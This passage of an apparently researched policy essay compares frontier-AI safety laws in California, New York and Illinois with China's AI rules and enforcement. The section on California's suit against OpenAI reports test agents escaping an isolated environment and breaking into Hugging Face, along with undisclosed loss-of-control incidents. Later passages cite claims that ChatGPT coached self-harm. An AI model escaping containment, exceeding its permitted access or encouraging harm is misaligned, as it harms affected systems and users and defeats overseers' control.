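New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act was originally tougher than SB 53, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a milder final version on March 27, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the final version requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as California's law and defines catastrophic risk the same way.

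Illinois followed on July 6 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which adds an annual audit by an independent third party. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) compares the three laws and finds them very similar apart from the audits. The main differences are:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
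| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |

Illinois also has a rule that looks a little like Chinese filing. A covered developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. But this is a registration, and the audit that follows checks whether the company obeys the law's rules on safety frameworks, not whether the model's answers are acceptable.

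Lawyers who advise AI companies disagree about whether the three laws amount to one standard or three. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework". Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as an addition to "an emerging patchwork". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's version "another unique state standard".

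The first view seems more accurate for the main duties. A company could publish one framework for all three states, report every incident within 72 hours and hire one auditor. It would still have to deal with three sets of officials, and New York's new oversight office can write further rules. But these tasks add work for some of the richest companies in the world, and none of the three states forbids what another requires.

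### How heavy is the patchwork?

The number of state AI bills makes the burden look larger than it is. By Richardson and Tanenblatt's count, states introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted at least 145, or about one in eight. Huang's "50 new regulations" were also still under consideration by states.

Many AI laws do not bind the companies that build models. For example, since October 1, 2026, a Connecticut law has required employers to disclose in mass-layoff notices whether AI was involved, according to Mills. A Virginia law, SB 384, requires state officials to study whether independent organizations could verify AI systems. In July 2026, Illinois became only the third state to require transparency from frontier developers, by DLA Piper's count.

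Besides those three laws, a frontier developer is subject to California's law on training-data disclosure, and if it runs a chatbot, it will have to comply with Colorado's chatbot law. Still, this list is much shorter than the total number of state AI laws suggests.

The cost figures in the Fortune commentary do not measure the cost of the main state AI laws. Its leading example is PerceptIn, a self-driving startup that budgeted $10,000 for compliance and paid more than $344,000 per deployment project. The company closed about two months before the commentary appeared. By then, Colorado's act had not taken effect and SB 53 was still weeks away, so neither can have imposed those costs, and the commentary does not say which rules did.

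Two of the commentary's other figures have similar problems. The annual cost of nearly $16,000 for a small business comes from California's privacy and cybersecurity requirements. The commentary also cites Harvard Kennedy School researchers who found that a 200 percent increase in fixed compliance costs would turn a startup's 13 percent operating margin into a 7 percent loss. If nothing else changes, that 20-point drop means compliance costs already consumed 10 percent of revenue before they tripled. The calculation shows how vulnerable such a startup would be, but it doesn't show that state AI laws have tripled any company's costs.

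Better evidence may come from Colorado, where the Attorney General's *ADMT Chatbot Pre Rulemaking Considerations Document* (2026) asked in June for comments on how the two new laws would affect businesses, including cost concerns and any supporting research.

The argument about startups is weakest for frontier models. SB 53 exempts any company that has not trained a model above the threshold, so it normally exempts a startup that builds an app on another company's model. But China's filing and registration rules apply to startups too.

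The argument is stronger for startups that sell software for decisions about people. Richardson and Tanenblatt give the example of a hiring tool that must meet California's rules on bias testing and four-year recordkeeping, Colorado's impact assessments, and New York City's independent bias audits. They call such requirements contradictory, though a company can meet all of them at once. Colorado has since repealed its impact assessments, and a company that keeps records for the four years California requires also satisfies Colorado's new three-year requirement. The remaining duties still add up, and Colorado's law and New York City's audit requirement apply whether or not the developer has trained an enormous model.

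Companies that prepared early for Colorado's 2024 act spent money on a law that the state postponed, a court blocked and the legislature then replaced. A comparison of the final texts would not include this cost. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, which is also the deadline for the detailed rules. Large companies can more easily afford lawyers to follow these changes than startups can.

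Defenders of the state laws reply that states are acting because Congress has not. When Newsom signed SB 53, he described it as a blueprint for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law also lets California designate a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as its own. A developer that meets that standard counts as complying with the state's reporting rules and need not report to California unless the federal standard requires it.

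The agreement among the three frontier laws may not last. California also enacted SB 813 in 2026, under which the state will certify independent organizations to verify companies' safety claims, according to Mills. On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend new safety plans, which Mills expects to include outside evaluators and wider reporting of incidents in which developers lose control of a model. If California adopts those measures and New York and Illinois do not, frontier developers will have a stronger case that they face a patchwork.

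## Where the two cases conflict: enforcement, harms covered and the pace of progress

Both cases so far rest mostly on what the laws require, but the burden on companies also depends on how strictly officials enforce them. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, argued in 2023 and 2024 that Chinese officials would enforce their AI rules leniently. If she is right, China is less strict in practice than the text of its rules implies.

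### Zhang's argument that China is lenient in practice

Zhang made an early version of the argument in a 2023 column in the Taipei Times. She pointed out that the CAC had let eight companies, including Baidu and SenseTime, launch their chatbots two weeks after the generative AI measures took effect. She expected regulators and courts to be lenient with AI companies that broke the law, as they had been with consumer internet companies in their early years. American developers, meanwhile, faced private lawsuits over copyright, privacy, defamation and discrimination.

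Zhang's longer 2024 paper, *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, examines the government's motives. The Chinese state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so strict rules would hurt its interests. The economy was also weak in 2023, and American limits on chip exports gave Beijing another reason to help its companies. Investors were nervous because a crackdown between 2020 and 2022 had wiped more than $1 trillion off the value of Chinese internet companies.

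Zhang sees the 2023 measures as partly a message to those investors. The CAC wrote the strict first draft alone, but six other government departments, including some responsible for promoting industry, signed the milder final version. The final text dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced banned content. It requires companies to respect intellectual property in their training data but doesn't define a violation. Investors, officials and judges could conclude from these changes that the supporters of growth had won.

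Zhang acknowledges that China has strict rules. She describes the pre-launch assessment as a licensing requirement, which no other country had at the time, and expects leniency mainly on matters other than content. She also thinks that leniency could allow AI accidents, and that the measures' "interim" status makes Beijing's promise to the industry less reliable.

### What the CAC has enforced since

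Most of the CAC's known enforcement of its AI rules came after Zhang's two works. By November 25, 2025, less than three months after China's labeling rules took effect, the CAC had acted against a group of apps that broke them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*. The authorities summoned the operators, set deadlines for corrections, and removed apps from stores or shut them down (MLex, *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules*, 2025).

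The best-known case came on April 28, 2026 and involved three products of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. They were Jianying, the Chinese version of the video editor CapCut; Jimeng AI, which generates images and video; and Maoxiang, an app for creating and talking to virtual characters. Chen and Cash reported for Reuters that the CAC found the products' labeling of AI content inadequate. Authorities summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalized the people responsible, but the CAC did not specify the penalties. The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law and the 2023 generative AI measures as well as the labeling rules, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026).

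Other campaigns have been much larger. In February 2026, regulators reported that 13,421 accounts had been penalized and more than 543,000 items removed, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026). A later campaign against harmful AI content removed or penalized more than 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps, according to a summary in the OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026).

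This record is evidence against a general prediction of leniency. The CAC publicly named products from ByteDance, one of China's largest technology companies. But the figures for posts and accounts mostly measure action against people who publish AI material, not companies that build models. They also come from campaigns, which Zhang describes as a long-standing Chinese method of enforcing law in bursts, so they may be a poor guide to enforcement in an ordinary month.

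The actions also concern labels and content, where Zhang expected the state to be strict, so they do not test her prediction about copyright or discrimination. And if ByteDance received only correction orders and warnings, with penalties for a few employees, the burden on the company was probably small. Zhang's argument looks too broad for content but still plausible elsewhere.

### California's suit against OpenAI

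The most important American enforcement case began on November 16, 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an attack by its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. In July, agents being tested had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

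The suit rests on two general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. He also relies on public nuisance law, which covers interference with a community's shared rights, arguing that OpenAI's conduct could endanger critical infrastructure and the public.

Bonta wants court orders forcing OpenAI to change its practices, along with restitution and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. He is also asking for $2,500 from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, for every proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation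 each, the defendants would owe a total of $400,000. A court might count violations differently, but the orders and the surrender of profits could matter far more to OpenAI than that sum.

Part of the dispute is over how much OpenAI has disclosed. Bonta's office subpoenaed the company on September 30. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (quoted in Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

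California's law on catastrophic AI risk, SB 53, was in force when the Hugging Face attack happened, but it did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). SB 53 requires companies to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and this attack exposed data. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter SB 1047, thinks Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

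SB 53 may apply more directly to another complaint. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to for its latest models, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so breaking such a commitment could lead to a fine. California did not appear to have fined anyone under the law by early December.

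The lack of fines does not by itself make SB 53 a failure. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law is meant to produce evidence for later rules by having companies design and disclose their own precautions and having the government check their claims. But the paper also calls for California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and the Hugging Face attack shows that the state cannot yet count on SB 53 to provide it.

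American enforcement is slower than the CAC's. Four months passed between the attack and the suit, and a judgment could take much longer. But Bonta had to state his allegations publicly, and OpenAI can contest them in court. In the ByteDance case, outsiders do not know the penalties.

### A chatbot, a screening tool and an internal model

China is clearly stricter about public chatbots before launch because of its filing procedure. American states mostly act after people complain of harm. Boone reports that when California sued in November, at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others. The Florida Attorney General's Office is seeking damages from the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's trade practices law. OpenAI says it has built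 protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

The two countries also disagree about what counts as harm. Some of China's chatbot tests protect the Communist Party's control of information, but a chatbot's refusal to criticize the government does not make users safer. Other tests cover discrimination and danger to health, which American states also worry about. Zhang wrote in 2024 that China's measures offered the public little protection. That judgment is now out of date for AI companions, since the July 2026 rules deal with addiction, suicide and child protection.

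China's generative AI measures normally do not apply to a tool that screens applicants for jobs or loans, because an employer or bank uses the tool internally, and it might only calculate a score. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 is more relevant. Article 24 requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair. If a decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse to accept a decision that software made alone.

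In the United States, federal law prohibits discrimination in hiring and lending, and lenders must give rejected applicants their reasons. New York City also requires an independent bias audit of hiring tools, which Article 24 does not, and Colorado will require explanations and an opportunity for human review from 2027. China has a national rule specifically on automated decisions, while the most demanding American rules apply only in some places, leaving applicants elsewhere with fewer rights. It is hard to call either country stricter here without enforcement records. Colorado's duties have not begun, and the CAC actions above do not concern hiring or lending.

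The order is reversed for a powerful model that its developer uses only internally. Article 2 of China's generative AI measures exempts such use, an exception Zhang calls extremely important. A Chinese laboratory could train a model and use it for months to write code or run experiments without filing it. General laws, such as those on hacking, would still apply, and the 2026 ethics rules could require a review of some research.

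SB 53 explicitly covers internal use and requires large developers to send California risk summaries even for models they never release. A check made only before public launch can come too late. OpenAI has acknowledged, for example, that the Hugging Face attack involved experimental models under evaluation. California's requirement is modest, since OpenAI did not have to report the attack itself, but China's generative AI measures have no equivalent.

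### China's plans for the risks its rules leave out

China has begun to address these risks in guidance. The 2025 edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework covered loss of human control and the use of AI to develop nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Version 3.0, published in September 2026, also covers the growing autonomy of AI agents, flaws in open-source models and effects on employment. It includes a dedicated mechanism for managing the risks of agents, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

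The framework is not binding by itself, so a company that ignores its advice on loss of control breaks the law only if it also violates a binding rule. The framework could still become more than advice. The chatbot tests started as a technical document and became close to compulsory. Officials could do the same with tests for dangerous capabilities, although filing would have to change before it could cover models that are never released.

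A general AI law could close that gap. On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said the country would speed up work on basic, comprehensive AI legislation. Wang promised the same for laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and for safety standards and ethical rules covering a system's whole life cycle. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes that China still has no single national law devoted to AI. In March, the justice minister, He Rong, also promised faster research on AI legislation.

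Neither statement settles whether the law would make China stricter. "Life cycle" could include training and internal use, but the phrase is too general to show that it will. Which agency leads the work may also matter. Zhang lists the planning commission among the agencies that promote AI and counterbalance the CAC, so a law it shapes might contain as much industrial policy as restriction.

### Regulation and the capability gap

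The third disagreement is about whether regulation slows progress. Sheehan accepts that early waits for approval slowed launches, and reports that companies that left generative AI moved to industrial uses of AI. But China has largely caught up since the rules took effect in 2023, when its best models were far behind American ones and many expected the gap to widen. In early 2025, the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek caused American technology stocks to lose hundreds of billions of dollars in value.

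Zhang's eight quick approvals are compatible with Sheehan's long waits. Baidu and SenseTime were established companies with the staff to handle a complicated procedure, and others could have waited much longer. Sheehan adds that regulators have since learned a great deal from regular meetings with companies, which has made enforcement more streamlined and reasonable. Companies may therefore face shorter delays now than they did in 2023.

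China's progress under these rules is good evidence that a country can regulate AI strictly and still advance fast. It does not show that the rules did not slow progress, let alone that they helped. Sheehan himself says that regulation did not cause China to catch up, and that capital, research talent and computing power matter much more than policy. China produces more leading AI researchers than any other country, while American companies have far more money and computing power. He thinks those advantages helped the United States regain some of its lead in the year before June 2026.

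Measuring how much the rules have slowed Chinese AI would require knowing how it would have developed with the same people, money and chips but without the rules. The gap between China and the United States does not show this. Chinese laboratories might be behind because they have less computing power, or they might have overtaken American ones if fewer companies had left the field in 2023. Their progress since then fits both possibilities.

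Benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, are also a poor way to detect the burdens of filing. Because the measures exempt research, a laboratory can keep training better models while it waits to launch a chatbot. The delay hurts its sales and its users but may not lower its benchmark scores. The companies that gave up are also missing from rankings of the best models. A better test would compare how long companies wait for filing, how many withdraw, and how soon the same model becomes available in China and abroad.

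The argument that American state laws will let China win has the same problem. The United States built its lead before most of those laws took effect. SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026, and the New York, Illinois and new Colorado laws start in 2027, so American progress to date provides little evidence of how these laws will affect future progress.
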